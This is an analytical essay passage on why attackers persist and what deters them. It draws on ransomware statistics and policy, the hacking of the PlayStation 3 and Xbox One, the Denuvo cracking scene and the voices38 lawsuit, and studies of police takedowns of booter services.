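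Attackers may also stay because they have few other uses for their skills, but there is little evidence for this. Security companies pay people to break into networks, so low local wages or a criminal past would have to be what keeps attackers out of legal work. Researchers do see criminals move between gangs. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) identifies the operator of the Devman gang as a former affiliate of Conti and Black Basta. He may have had no good alternative, or ransomware may have paid better than a good legal job.

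Many attackers also have little to fear from the police, which keeps the chance of punishment, *q*, low. Most of the gangs that attack the UK operate from Russia, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). The UK has imposed sanctions on 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, but sanctions are much less of a threat than prison. Gangs were just as safe from the police when there were fewer attacks, so this safety doesn't explain why attacks rose in 2025. Cheaper access and new gangs are better explanations.

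### Police action against large gangs

In February 2024, British and American police and their partners disrupted LockBit, then one of the largest gangs. Another leading gang collapsed the same year. Payments reported to the US Treasury fell by a third in 2024, from $1.1 billion to $734 million, while the number of incidents fell by only 2%. The Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026), which gives these figures, lists police action against two gangs as a possible cause. The raid on LockBit may have cut income both by disrupting the gang and by showing victims that its promises to delete data were worthless.

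But victims were already paying less often before the raid, and payments can recover. They fell in 2022 but reached $1.1 billion in 2023, according to ASIS's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. LockBit itself came back and claimed 163 victims in the first quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter, although its numbers then fell and it dropped out of the top ten. Researchers quoted by Pogorelec suggest that its former affiliates had formed new partnerships and declined to return. If so, the police did lasting damage to LockBit, but many of the people who worked for it carried on elsewhere.

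Corsin Camichel, who founded the leak-site tracker eCrime.ch, therefore recommends going after access brokers and the tools that many gangs share. Police did some of this in May 2025, when they seized servers and disrupted several programs that gangs used to get into networks. Private offers of access rose to 1,127 in June and then fell to 641 in December, which might be a delayed effect. But the price of access fell by more than two-thirds over the longer period, and it should have risen if gangs had been struggling to find access. Chainalysis concludes that such operations raised gangs' costs without drastically reducing attacks.

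### Banning payments

A victim that pays may solve its own problem but also helps to fund attacks on others. On 3 December 2026, the UK government said it would ban payments by public bodies, including hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations. It hopes criminals will leave these organisations alone if they can't make money from them. Discouraging public bodies from paying is worthwhile because, in Sophos's figures, 72% of state and local government victims paid, more than in any other sector.

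The ban may not affect attackers' decisions. Gangs often attack whichever organisation they can get into, and the government will not publish its list of critical infrastructure operators. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell which victims it covers, and a government spokesperson did not respond. Public bodies and healthcare together made up about a quarter of Coveware's cases in early 2026. An attacker who chose targets at random would lose about a quarter of his income if a ban covered all of these organisations, they all obeyed it, and they would otherwise have paid as much as other victims. Gangs have recently kept attacking after losses of roughly that size. An attacker who can recognise a hospital or school might avoid it, but he could attack a private company instead, since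 most companies could still legally pay.

A ban could also leave a hospital without its records when paying might have restored them. Veeam cites research that found 35% to 41% higher mortality when ransomware hit hospitals. But payment is a slow remedy, since recovery in Coveware's cases takes eight days on average even with a decryption key. Parliament still has to pass the UK ban, so nobody can measure its effect yet. The government has dropped an earlier plan to make other victims declare payments in advance, which would have let officials block illegal ones. Medium and large organisations will instead have to report attacks within 72 hours and disclose payments after making them.

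### What would count as exit

Attackers will have left ransomware when the people who carry out the attacks stop and don't move to another kind of extortion. A gang's closure doesn't show this, because its affiliates can join another gang. Better evidence would be fewer attacks per insured company, or fewer reports from UK organisations once reporting becomes mandatory, since neither measure depends on what gangs claim. If attackers are leaving, brokers should also sell less access to hacked networks, and affiliates whose cryptocurrency accounts investigators already know should stop receiving ransoms from any gang. The fall in attacks would have to last well over a year to be more convincing than the one in 2022.

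None of this has happened yet. Brokers' income was roughly flat in 2025 even though access had become cheaper, so gangs were probably buying more of it. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Check Point counted 2,830 claimed victims, GuidePoint counted 2,760, and the research site Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks. Each was that firm's highest quarterly total on record.

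## Game consoles: hobbyists who want to run their own software

Ransomware gangs keep attacking because they expect to earn more that way than any other, but many people who break the security of game consoles earn nothing from it. They own the console and want to run their own programs on it or find out how it works. Under the decision rule, a lawful way to tinker might deter them where extra obstacles would not. Sony let PlayStation 3 owners run other software from 2006 and withdrew that permission in two steps, in 2009 and 2010, so we can compare what hackers did before and after.

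### One lock for three groups

Console makers often sell the machine for less than it costs to build and earn the money back on games. A buyer who installs Linux, a free operating system, and never buys a game leaves the maker with a loss. *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil, 2005) describes how Microsoft tried to keep three groups off the original Xbox of 2001: Linux users, pirates with copied games, and people who wrote homebrew (unlicensed programs such as media players and emulators of older consoles). Microsoft used a single security system against all three, so groups with little else in common had to break the same protection and could use one another's results. Sony officially supported Linux on the rival PlayStation 2, and according to Steil no Linux hackers attacked it.

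Steil belonged to the Xbox Linux Project, so he was describing his own side. He advised manufacturers to find out what each group of attackers wants and to give them as much of it as they can without causing harm. His project wanted to help Microsoft close security holes quietly in return for a way to run Linux. Microsoft refused to talk, so the hackers published their work, but they disguised the code and restricted it to Linux to slow down pirates. They still expected someone to adapt it eventually to run copied games.

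In 2007, Steil showed a hacker conference a table of locked devices, with the time each had lasted and the reason hackers had broken it. Steil's *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010) brings the table up to date. These are the most telling rows:

| Device | Year | Time to hack | Motive | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 | 1999 | unknown | piracy | none listed |
| GameCube | 2001 | 12 months | homebrew | piracy |
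| Xbox | 2001 | 4 months | Linux, homebrew | piracy |
| PlayStation Portable | 2004 | 2 months | homebrew | piracy |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 12 months | Linux, homebrew | leaked keys |
| Wii | 2006 | 1 month | Linux | piracy |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 4 years | piracy, homebrew | none listed |

Steil concludes that hackers break consoles to run Linux or homebrew, and that piracy follows because the same lock blocks homebrew and pirated games. He also finds that better security usually takes longer to break, with two exceptions. The GameCube's security was weak, but it lasted a year because many hackers were busy with the more powerful Xbox, which was their best alternative under the decision rule. Steil thinks the PlayStation 3 lasted so long because its owners could already run Linux.

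The table does not fully support him. Steil writes that nobody in it hacked a device in order to run copied games, yet he lists piracy as the motive for the PlayStation 2. The PlayStation 2 also appears to contradict the idea that a lawful way to run Linux protects a console, since Sony supported Linux on it and hackers broke it anyway. But Steil gives no date for the hack, which may have come before the Linux kit. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, recalls that Sony released the kit almost two years after the console and charged an extra €500 for it.

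Readers of Steil's post also disputed his history. One, who signed as John, wrote that hackers had broken nearly all of these consoles for piracy and used homebrew as publicity or as protection from lawsuits. He said he had developed such a hack and added anti-piracy features only to protect himself. Felix Domke, who had hacked the Xbox 360, replied that hobbyists usually do the inventive work and businesses exploit it afterwards, because few people will invest in a search that may find nothing. But Domke agreed that the table omits a 2006 hack of the Xbox 360's disc drive that was used for piracy. If we include that hack, piracy was a motive for an early hack of three of the eight consoles in Steil's full table.

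Nobody can check John's story, and a hacker who fears a lawsuit has an obvious reason to say he only wanted to run Linux. Most of the evidence about motives here comes from hackers themselves.

### How hackers broke the PlayStation 3

Sony released the PlayStation 3 in 2006 with a feature called OtherOS, which let owners install Linux. Sony advertised the feature and sponsored work to adapt Linux to the console, though Linux could not use all of the hardware. In September 2009, Sony released a slimmer model without OtherOS.

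In January 2010, George Hotz, a young programmer from New Jersey already known for hacking the iPhone, announced that he had gained access to the console's memory and processor. He had used OtherOS to do it. IEEE Spectrum's *How Sony's Antipiracy Approach Made It a Hacker Target* quotes him telling the BBC that he had "an awesome new power" and wasn't sure how to wield it. Sony feared that others would use his technique to run copied games. In April, citing security concerns, it removed OtherOS from older consoles through an update that owners had to install to keep using online features.

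In August, the Australian company OzMods announced PSJailbreak, a plug-in device that let console owners run both homebrew and copied games. Hobbyists figured out how it worked and adapted the method to other gadgets, so people no longer had to buy the device. Sony soon blocked the method with another update.

Then, on 29 December, a group called fail0verflow, whose members had worked on hacking Nintendo's Wii, presented a much deeper break at a conference in Berlin. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal*, Sony could hardly repair the damage without making existing games unplayable. The group said it acted because Sony had removed Linux, and denied that it wanted to help pirates.

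### Whether Linux had protected it

The *Console Hacking 2010* slides (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010) replace the PlayStation 3's four years in Steil's table with 12 months, counted from when Sony closed the console to Linux. On that count, it lasted no longer than the Xbox 360 or the GameCube. But counting from 2009 makes sense only if hardly anyone had tried to hack the console before then, which is what the hackers wanted to prove. In *Deep Insecurity*, published by GamesIndustry.biz, Rob Fahey has no doubt that plenty of people were trying long before Sony removed Linux, since devices that let consoles run copied games were lucrative.

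The order of events also only partly fits the hackers' account. OzMods, a company selling a product, broke the console's security before the hobbyists did. It announced its device about four months after Sony removed Linux from older consoles, and one of Steil's commenters doubted that anyone could develop and manufacture one that quickly. If he is right, OzMods started before the removal in April, and the availability of lawful Linux on millions of older consoles did not deter it. The slim model's lack of Linux might have encouraged OzMods, but a company that expects to sell to pirates has a motive without it.

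Hotz doesn't fit well either. Steil thinks the missing feature on the slim model motivated Hotz, while some commenters thought he wanted to be the first to succeed. Either way, he carried out his attack from inside OtherOS, so he was attacking a console on which he could already lawfully run Linux.

A commenter on Hacker News offers another explanation for the delay. Early hackers spent years trying to break out of Linux into the rest of the system, a route that Sony had protected well. The eventual commercial attack took an easier route that didn't involve Linux. If this is right, OtherOS protected the console partly by drawing hackers to the harder route, which might not happen on another machine.

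Domke has better evidence for the hobbyist motive. People kept working to bring Linux back after free versions of PSJailbreak existed, when anyone who only wanted copied games could have stopped. He expected them to destroy the rest of the console's security along the way, and fail0verflow largely did. Sony's update weakens this argument a little, because it gave pirates a reason to want a new hack too.

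Linux probably kept some of the most skilled hackers from attacking the PlayStation 3. Fahey suggests that those capable of finding new flaws mostly ignored the console while it ran Linux, and that those who wanted to profit from piracy weren't good enough to break it alone. That would explain why the console took so long to break and why earlier attempts failed. It would also mean that giving hobbyists a legitimate way to run their own software has to satisfy only a small group. By fail0verflow's figures, about one million people used the Wii's main program for launching homebrew, equal to 1.4% of the 73 million consoles sold.

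One console is not enough to show how much Linux helped the PlayStation 3 stay secure for four years. The speed with which it was hacked after 2009 probably exaggerates the effect, because removing a feature is different from never having offered it. Owners had paid for an advertised feature, and one of them filed a class action in April 2010. Fahey writes that many hackers who had never thought about the PlayStation 3 were furious. Some of fail0verflow's determination may have come from resentment that Sony had withdrawn Linux.

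Sony then turned to punishment, suing Hotz and fail0verflow in January 2011. Hotz settled in March, agreeing not to circumvent the protection on any Sony device and to pay $10,000 each time he distributed hacking tools or information. Meanwhile, the activist group Anonymous took up his cause and flooded Sony's websites with traffic. In April, intruders broke into the PlayStation Network, which held data on 77 million accounts. Sony told Congress that the attacks on it were retaliation for enforcing its intellectual property rights. That seems true of Anonymous, at least, which means the lawsuit restrained one curious attacker but brought in others who had a cause.

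### The Xbox One: a high price and a developer mode

Microsoft took a different approach with the Xbox One, released in 2013. Microsoft says Tony Chen led the work on the console's security from 2011 to 2013. He explained the design in a series of talks in 2019. According to an attendee's account, 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), the target was for a hack to cost more than ten games, or about $600.

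That figure is aimed at people who want free games. At $60 a game, an owner who spent $600 on a hack would have to copy more than ten games to save money. A $150 device, the price that one of Steil's commenters mentions for console hacks, pays for itself on the third. An owner who planned to copy thirty games would still save $1,200 with a $600 hack, so that price would not deter everybody, but it would leave a much smaller market for anyone selling hacks. Steil had advised the opposite in 2005, arguing that extra obstacles are worthless and that a manufacturer should make an attack impossible or not bother. He was thinking of hobbyists, who don't compare the cost of a hack with the price of games.

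Microsoft also gave hobbyists a lawful way to run their own software, including emulators, by letting owners switch an ordinary Xbox One into a developer mode. Bought games do not run in this mode, according to Microsoft's *Xbox Developer Mode activation*. One commenter on Hacker News remembers a Microsoft developer saying, in a talk on console security, that the mode was a deliberate attempt to stop pirates and homebrew enthusiasts from working together. Steil had recommended exactly that, but this account of Microsoft's intent is one person's recollection. Neither 3mdeb's account nor the abstract of another of the talks, Chen's *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019), mentions developer mode.

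Microsoft said publicly that it wanted more developers. It announced developer mode on 30 March 2016, more than two years after the Xbox One went on sale (SiliconANGLE, 2016). By then the console had lasted over twice as long as any in Steil's table except the PlayStation 3. Developer mode can't explain those first two years, though the promise of it may have helped. In July 2014, a company spokesperson was still assuring "developers and hobbyists" that they would be able to make games for the Xbox One, according to *Microsoft reaffirms commitment to let retail Xbox One units to be used* (l33tdawg, 2014).

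Other explanations are at least as good. Most Xbox One games also came out on PCs, where pirates and cheats could get what they wanted more easily. Hobbyists could run emulators on many cheap devices, so they had better alternatives than before, regardless of what Microsoft did. Others on Hacker News reject the idea that nobody cared. One writes that the people who had hacked the Xbox 360 were eager to attack its successor but were simply "outgunned". Developer mode's restricted memory, identity check and, at first, a fee may also have limited its appeal.

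### Breaking a console nobody needs to pirate

In March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented the first public break of the Xbox One's deepest layer of security. An earlier exploit had let people copy games off the console, according to a commenter on Hacker News, but Gaasedelen's gave full control. Microsoft can't repair the flaw because it is in the chip. The exploit works only on the original 2013 model, as Microsoft had strengthened later versions.

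By this time there was little money in hacking the Xbox One. Newer consoles had largely replaced it, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* judges the attack too complex for widespread use and more helpful to research than to piracy. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* says the attack took custom equipment, long study of how the console behaves and automated campaigns of up to millions of attempts. No pirate would go to that much trouble to avoid buying old games. In the decision rule, nearly all of the reward must have come from *V*, the value of the attempt itself, or from the respect of other researchers.

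The console's reputation probably increased that reward. Woods recalls in *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft's "Most Secure Product Ever"* that Microsoft's head of operating system security had called it the company's most secure product ever. The abstract of Gaasedelen's RE//verse talk, *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), ends by suggesting that "unhackable" sounds like a challenge. Curiosity and status are hard to separate here, since he presented the work to his professional peers. According to a commenter who says he followed the effort, Gaasedelen had worked on it for years, so the date of the talk shows when he succeeded rather than when he became interested.

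The same thing has happened with an even older console. In icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2*, a console hacker recounts searching the Xbox 360's core security software for flaws and finding nothing significant. After seven years as a professional security engineer, he returned to it, calling it "the final boss" of his time as a console hacker. He came back partly because it had been so difficult, and by then he was much better at the work.

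### Two kinds of curiosity

Gaasedelen could have used developer mode and Hotz had Linux, but both still hacked their consoles because neither option offered what they seem to have wanted. For a hobbyist who wants to run an emulator, the payoff from hacking, *B*, is a console that runs it. Developer mode gives him that without the work or the legal risk, so his best alternative, *A*, is now worth at least as much as the hack. But a person who enjoys defeating security gains nothing from permission to install an emulator. His lawful alternative would have to let him defeat security, as a job testing it would, or a bounty like those AI developers pay for jailbreaks.

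An outlet, such as a lawful way to run Linux, can still protect the console by reducing the number of people trying to break it. Suppose that breaking a console takes 40 years of spare-time work. Twenty hobbyists who share what they learn would finish in two years. If lawful Linux satisfies fifteen of them, the other five would need eight years. If the manufacturer instead made the console twice as hard to break, all twenty would need four years. With both measures, the remaining five would need sixteen. The true gain is smaller, because real hacking can't be divided so evenly and the few who remain are likely to be the most skilled and stubborn.

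For Microsoft, such a delay was nearly as good as permanent security, because a console earns most of its money within several years and Gaasedelen succeeded after that. Delay is worth much less to a defender whose secret would be just as dangerous if stolen twelve years later.

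## Denuvo and the game-cracking scene: working for recognition

Curiosity and status were hard to tell apart as motives in the Xbox One hack. Game crackers, who defeat the copy protection on PC games, are easier to study because they compete openly for recognition. Under the decision rule, a stronger defence is most likely to encourage attackers like these. Since 2014, the protection software Denuvo has made their work much harder, so we can see who gave up and who carried on.

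### How the scene awards status

The scene is a network of groups that compete to release pirated films, music and software. Separate parts of the scene handle different media and have their own rules and standards. Eve (2020), a literature scholar, describes prestige as the scene's currency. Members who earn prestige gain access to its private sites. Eve says they value this access mainly for how it improves their reputation and care very little about the free software. The scene also refuses to operate on sites that charge money.

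In *Warez*, Eve finds a culture of ranking and one-upmanship among pirates, rather than the desire for equal access to culture that many people assume. This competition also seems to keep order among people who can't take their disputes to court. *Order in the Warez Scene* treats the groups' playful competition as an institution and analyses it using the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources. In *Welcome to the scene*, the criminologists Décary-Hétu, Morselli and Leman-Langlois (2012) studied social organisation and recognition among these hackers.

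This makes crackers hard to deter by cutting off their income. Microsoft could shut down sellers of counterfeit software by stopping their card payments, but a group that gives its work away doesn't take card payments.

The two best-known crackers of 2026 worked more publicly than a scene group would. *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (Sobiraj, 2026) describes DenuvOwO as a P2P group, meaning that it released games directly to the public. The other, voices38, may be one person or several and announced new cracks on Reddit. Their audience included ordinary players as well as other crackers, and the scene's norms may have influenced them less.

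### How Denuvo thinned the field

Publishers add Denuvo to a game to stop people tampering with it. While the game runs, Denuvo checks that the copy is authorised, and a cracker has to find and disable those checks. Publishers mainly want to protect the first weeks of sales. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* describes a 2024 University of North Carolina study, which found that a cracked game earned about 20% less over its first 12 weeks. After that, a crack made almost no difference. PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* gives 20% as the upper limit, for a crack in the first week, so later cracks presumably cost publishers less.

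So Denuvo has done its job if it lasts three months. It has had mixed success, according to Tom's Hardware:

| Period | What changed | Time until pirates could play |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Denuvo launched | about a month |
| From 2016 | Denuvo upgraded | about a year and a half |
| 2017 | crackers caught up | often the day of release |
| From 2018 | Denuvo added a layer of scrambled code | weeks or months at first |
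| 2020–2025 | further upgrades | most games stayed uncracked |
| Early 2026 | crackers found a way around it | often hours |

The main crackers almost gave up during the long gap after the 2016 upgrade, but by the next year they were cracking games on the day of release, so the upgrade had not deterred them for good. A commenter on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release* (2017) argued that a single day of protection was worse than useless, because the licence fee and angry customers would cost more than the extra sales would earn.

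The more lasting change came after 2019. From 2020 to 2025, apparently only two crackers worked on Denuvo, first Empress and then voices38. TechPowerUp describes an earlier period when the Italian group CPY had just beaten one version of Denuvo and Voksi, a Bulgarian programmer from the rival group Revolt, was already analysing the next.

The work itself probably drove most of the other crackers away. Dismantling Denuvo by hand could take months for one game. Tom's Hardware points out that it requires skill, stubbornness and free time, and that few people with all three will work for nothing. People with that much skill can find paid work, so their best alternative, *A*, is likely to be good. But nobody seems to have asked the crackers why they left, and some may have had reasons unrelated to Denuvo.

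### A way around the lock

In December 2025, a collective called MKDev published a method for bypassing Denuvo without removing it. The method uses a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath Windows, to intercept Denuvo's checks and return false results, which is much easier than removing the checks. When *Resident Evil Requiem* came out on 27 February 2026, pirates had a working bypass within about an hour. DSOGaming reported that people could play a pirated copy of another big game, *Pragmata*, the day before its official release. Crackers soon claimed to have bypassed every Denuvo game except those for virtual-reality headsets.

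Denuvo's owner, the security company Irdeto, promised updated versions. One may have helped a little, because TechSpot reports that DenuvOwO, which used the hypervisor method, took days rather than hours to bypass Denuvo in a *Mega Man* collection.

The bypass was risky for players, who had to turn off Windows features that protect against malicious software. A flaw in the hypervisor could also have given an intruder control of the whole computer. FitGirl, who repackages pirated games for easier downloading, at first refused to distribute bypassed games. According to TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* (2026), FitGirl relented once the bypass no longer required players to disable Secure Boot, which checks the software a computer loads when it starts. FitGirl labelled the bypassed games clearly and promised to replace them with traditional cracks if any appeared.

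About six weeks after the launch of *Requiem*, voices38 released a crack for it. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo properly cracked in Resident Evil* reports that voices38 apparently made the crack in two weeks, after spending much longer building tools for recent versions of Denuvo.

### Why crack a game that pirates could already play?

This crack came six weeks after the bypass, so a race to be first can't explain it. The simplest explanation is that players wanted something safer. A full crack let them keep their Windows protections on, and commenters at Tom's Hardware said it also worked offline and on Linux. It seemed to run better too. In one comparison, the cracked game produced about 5% more frames per second than the bypassed one and used up to 2 GB less graphics memory, but this is weak evidence because, as a commenter pointed out, the two copies used different builds. DSOGaming also writes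 that Denuvo still runs in the background of these cracks, while Tom's Hardware says voices38 fully disabled it.

Players were pleased because they wanted a safer crack, but that doesn't explain what voices38 got out of it. Someone who gives a crack away benefits from demand only through thanks, reputation, donations or the satisfaction of helping. Voices38 may have received donations, since the text files in the releases list cryptocurrency addresses and Denuvo says it has traced some of voices38's cryptocurrency transactions. We don't know the amounts, so we can't say whether the money mattered.

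There is better evidence for status as a motive. In July 2026, a member of DenuvOwO called lava1879 answered a player whose cracked copy of *Assassin's Creed Shadows* kept crashing. According to *D加密黑客内讧！DenuvOwO怒喷voices38破解质量低* (2026), a report on the Chinese gaming site 3DM, lava1879 explained the technical fault and suggested that voices38 didn't understand it. voices38 replied by asking how much someone who only copied and pasted could know about Denuvo. Then lava1879 brought up voices38's old threat to release a perfect crack of *Persona 5 Royal* unless MKDev fixed the flaws in its bypass. People who cared only about giving players a safe copy would have little reason to make such a threat or to argue in public.

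The choice of games also suggests that demand was not the only motive. The 26 games that Denuvo later accused voices38 of cracking include *FIFA 20*, *FIFA 21*, *PES 2020* and *F1 2021*. These sports series release a new edition nearly every year, so probably few players were still waiting for cracks of the old ones. But they would still count for a cracker who wanted to beat as many protected games as possible. They may also have been practice, since older versions of Denuvo are presumably easier to break.

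By late summer, voices38 was working much faster. Sobiraj (2026), in *Voices38 brachte fünf Denuvo-Cracks auf einen Streich*, reports that voices38 released five cracks at once after a 21-day pause, and judges that the tools had become highly effective. Once the tools existed, each new crack took less work, so *C* had fallen. The faster pace therefore doesn't mean that voices38's motives had grown stronger. Most likely, voices38 wanted recognition and found that safe, complete cracks were a good way to get it.

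The quarrel did not slow either side down. After voices38 complained that the bypass didn't work on Linux, DenuvOwO made it work. The quarrel later ended with voices38 promising to repair four games. This kind of rivalry improves pirated games, so a defender shouldn't count on quarrels to break up a group of crackers. A quarrel would help a defender if it led one side to expose the other's identity, which doesn't seem to have happened here.

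### Fewer crackers, more recognition for each

When Denuvo gets harder to crack, the crackers who remain have fewer rivals. Suppose admirers have 1,000 units of recognition to give for Denuvo cracks, and everyone who succeeds gets an equal share. If each cracker needs at least 50 units for the work to be worthwhile, there is room for twenty. If Denuvo makes the work hard enough that each needs 400, there is room for only two, but each gets 500. Raising the threshold eightfold therefore removes eighteen of the twenty crackers, but removing the last one would require raising it to more than twenty times its original level.

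The same would be true if crackers shared a fixed sum of money. With status, though, the total may grow as Denuvo becomes famous. If beating Denuvo became twice as impressive and the total rose to 2,000, it could support five crackers who each needed 400 to continue. Real crackers differ in skill, and many of those who left might have been unable to break the newer versions however hard they tried. But the example shows how a defence can discourage nearly everyone and still leave one or two people with more reason to continue than before.

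The insult about copying and pasting fits this account. The bypass let people play *Requiem* six weeks before the full crack, but voices38 looked down on it because it was too easy. voices38 was a rival, though, and players who wanted the game at once probably disagreed.

Companies that fight crackers can make them more famous. In October 2026, the Entertainment Software Association, which represents many large game companies, asked the US government to put voices38 on its list of "notorious markets". Van der Sar writes in *Game Industry Asks U.S. to Flag Denuvo Cracker 'voices38'* that the list has traditionally named torrent sites, file hosts and streaming services. The association had a practical reason, since voices38 is a supplier to the people who repackage and distribute pirated games, but someone who works for recognition may be flattered to be listed.

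### The lawsuit against voices38

On 14 September 2026, Denuvo sued voices38 in a US federal court in California without knowing who they were. Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in any of the games, so it relied on a US law against bypassing digital locks. Van der Sar knows of no earlier case in which Denuvo sued a cracker in a US court (*Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*). voices38 responded on Reddit, "All is fine. Everything will continue as normal" (GamesRadar+, *Facing lawsuit from Denuvo, pirate who cracked the anti-piracy tool*).

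The lawsuit had a larger effect on people it didn't name. DenuvOwO, a group that had released more than 60 games, reportedly disbanded within two weeks, and one member cited the lawsuit as a concern. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Asks Court to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Reveals Crypto Transactions* adds that the piracy forum CS.RIN removed links to the group's releases. This is unusually direct evidence of deterrence by punishment, although it rests on a member's reported remarks and the group may have had other reasons to stop.

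DenuvOwO may have been less confident of staying anonymous. A group also runs more risk than a person working alone. If each of five members has a 5% chance of being identified, investigators have about a 23% chance of identifying at least one, who might then name the others. If the bypass earned less respect than a full crack, its makers also had less to lose by giving up.

Denuvo is still vulnerable after their departure. One forum user believed that every DenuvOwO release contained the source code for the bypass, which would make it fairly easy for someone else to take over. Sobiraj also reports that another group, RUNE, can now defeat Denuvo.

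In the weeks after the lawsuit, voices38 released no new cracks. This is weak evidence of deterrence, because voices38 had also taken a three-week break just before the lawsuit. Releases resumed in October with *Atomfall*, and *Phantom Blade Zero* followed in late November.

The threat made voices38 more careful. Their original Reddit account disappeared, and they announced their *Phantom Blade Zero* crack from a new one, with a zero in place of the "o" in the username. If Denuvo wins by default, it can more easily get accounts and download links removed. That could hurt someone who works for an audience, but so far voices38 has needed only a new username to reach players again.

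Denuvo still doesn't know who it is suing. The court let it demand records from Discord, Reddit and Valve, which runs the game store Steam. Discord had only a deleted account with no e-mail address, and Reddit refused to provide any records. Valve's records for seven accounts showed different billing names and pointed to at least five countries. Somebody apparently deleted one of those accounts on the day the court approved the demands. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that Denuvo asked for another 90 days in late November and said it was considering other leads, including the cryptocurrency addresses that voices38 publishes with each release.

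## Young offenders: warnings, arrests and takedowns of attack services

Denuvo could do little to voices38 without knowing who they were, but police do identify many of the young people who attack computers. They have tried warning them, arresting them and closing the attack services they use. This often deters casual attackers, at least for a while. It is much less effective with teenagers who already have a reputation to keep up.

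### Cheap attacks for teenagers

A booter is a website that sells attacks on other people's internet connections. The customer enters a target, and the booter floods it with traffic to knock it offline, typically for five to ten minutes. *Evidence based policing (of booters)*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, puts the price at around $20 for a month of unlimited ten-minute attacks. These attacks are strong enough to disconnect a home, a school or a poorly defended business.

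Booter customers usually have mild motives. Gamers want to retaliate against other players or push an opponent out of a match, and pupils want to disrupt online exams. Police believe that most customers are minors, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), though nobody has a census of their ages. Attacks tend to rise in the school holidays. Many customers wrongly think that using a booter is legal, and few take precautions. Only about 2% of visits to booter sites that police had seized came through a public proxy, which hides the visitor's IP address.

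Small obstacles put many of these customers off. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the people who had used it to pay vDOS, a large booter, switched to Bitcoin. Some of the others may have gone to a rival, but those who gave up rather than learn a new way to pay probably weren't strongly motivated.

### What police action did to the number of attacks

In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) measured how the number of attacks changed after police action. They couldn't run an experiment, so they used an interrupted time series. They modelled the weekly attack counts expected from usual growth and seasonal swings, then looked for periods when the real counts fell well below the expected ones.

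Most of their data came from decoy servers. Many booters send requests to other people's servers and forge the victim's address as the sender, so that the servers' much larger replies flood the victim. The decoys pose as such servers and record who is under attack. Between June 2016 and April 2019, the researchers found five significant drops, and each began close to a police action, a court case or the closure of a market:

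| Event | Date | Average fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market | October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the vDOS case | December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, then the biggest booter | April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of an author of Mirai, an attack program, amid other police actions | October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
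| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and arrests three operators | December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

Multiplying the size of each fall in attacks by its duration gives a rough estimate of how many attacks were prevented. By this estimate, the HackForums closure prevented the most, equivalent to nearly four ordinary weeks of attacks. The FBI's seizures and the Mirai sentencing each prevented a little over three weeks' worth, and the other two less than one. HackForums closed its booter market after a phone call between its owner and an FBI agent. The closure made booters harder to find and removed a place where customers compared them and encouraged one another.

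The researchers found the drops first and matched them to events afterwards. Their timeline has about a dozen events in under three years, so some drops could fall close to an event by chance. But the attack totals that booters publish on their websites fell at the same times. The researchers had collected these totals since late 2017. Differences between countries also support a causal link. After Dutch police led the action against Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% but fell in most other countries. The researchers think the extra attacks were reprisals, much like the attacks on Sony after it sued George Hotz.

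### Search adverts and new customers

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts that warned people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Growth in attacks on UK targets almost stopped, with the slope of the trend falling from 3.2 in 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign. In the US, where nobody saw the adverts, the slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

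This comparison uses the victim's country as a stand-in for the attacker's, which is reasonable if gamers mostly attack people they play against. A British court also sentenced a teenager in the vDOS case just before the adverts began, but the drop linked to that case lasted three weeks, while UK attacks stayed flat until August, when they jumped and began to grow again. Police elsewhere in Europe tried similar adverts with mixed short-term results, so the British result may be partly due to luck or timing.

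Collier and colleagues think booting depends on a widely shared belief that it is harmless and more or less legal, and that the adverts undermined this belief among people who had not yet started. They doubt that the adverts worked by making customers weigh the risk of punishment, but an advert that mentions the law can also make a reader worry about the police, so the two effects are hard to separate. Either way, if the adverts mainly kept out new customers, the effect would fade once the adverts stopped, because more teenagers discover booters every year.

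### How quickly the services came back

On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 large booters, about half of those operating, and police arrested six people in the US and an 18-year-old in the UK. Vu and colleagues found that 25 of the 48 returned, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023, police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 came back, after a median of 42 hours. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), a study of the FBI's 2018 seizures, found that one booter's replacement site was among the million most popular websites within three days.

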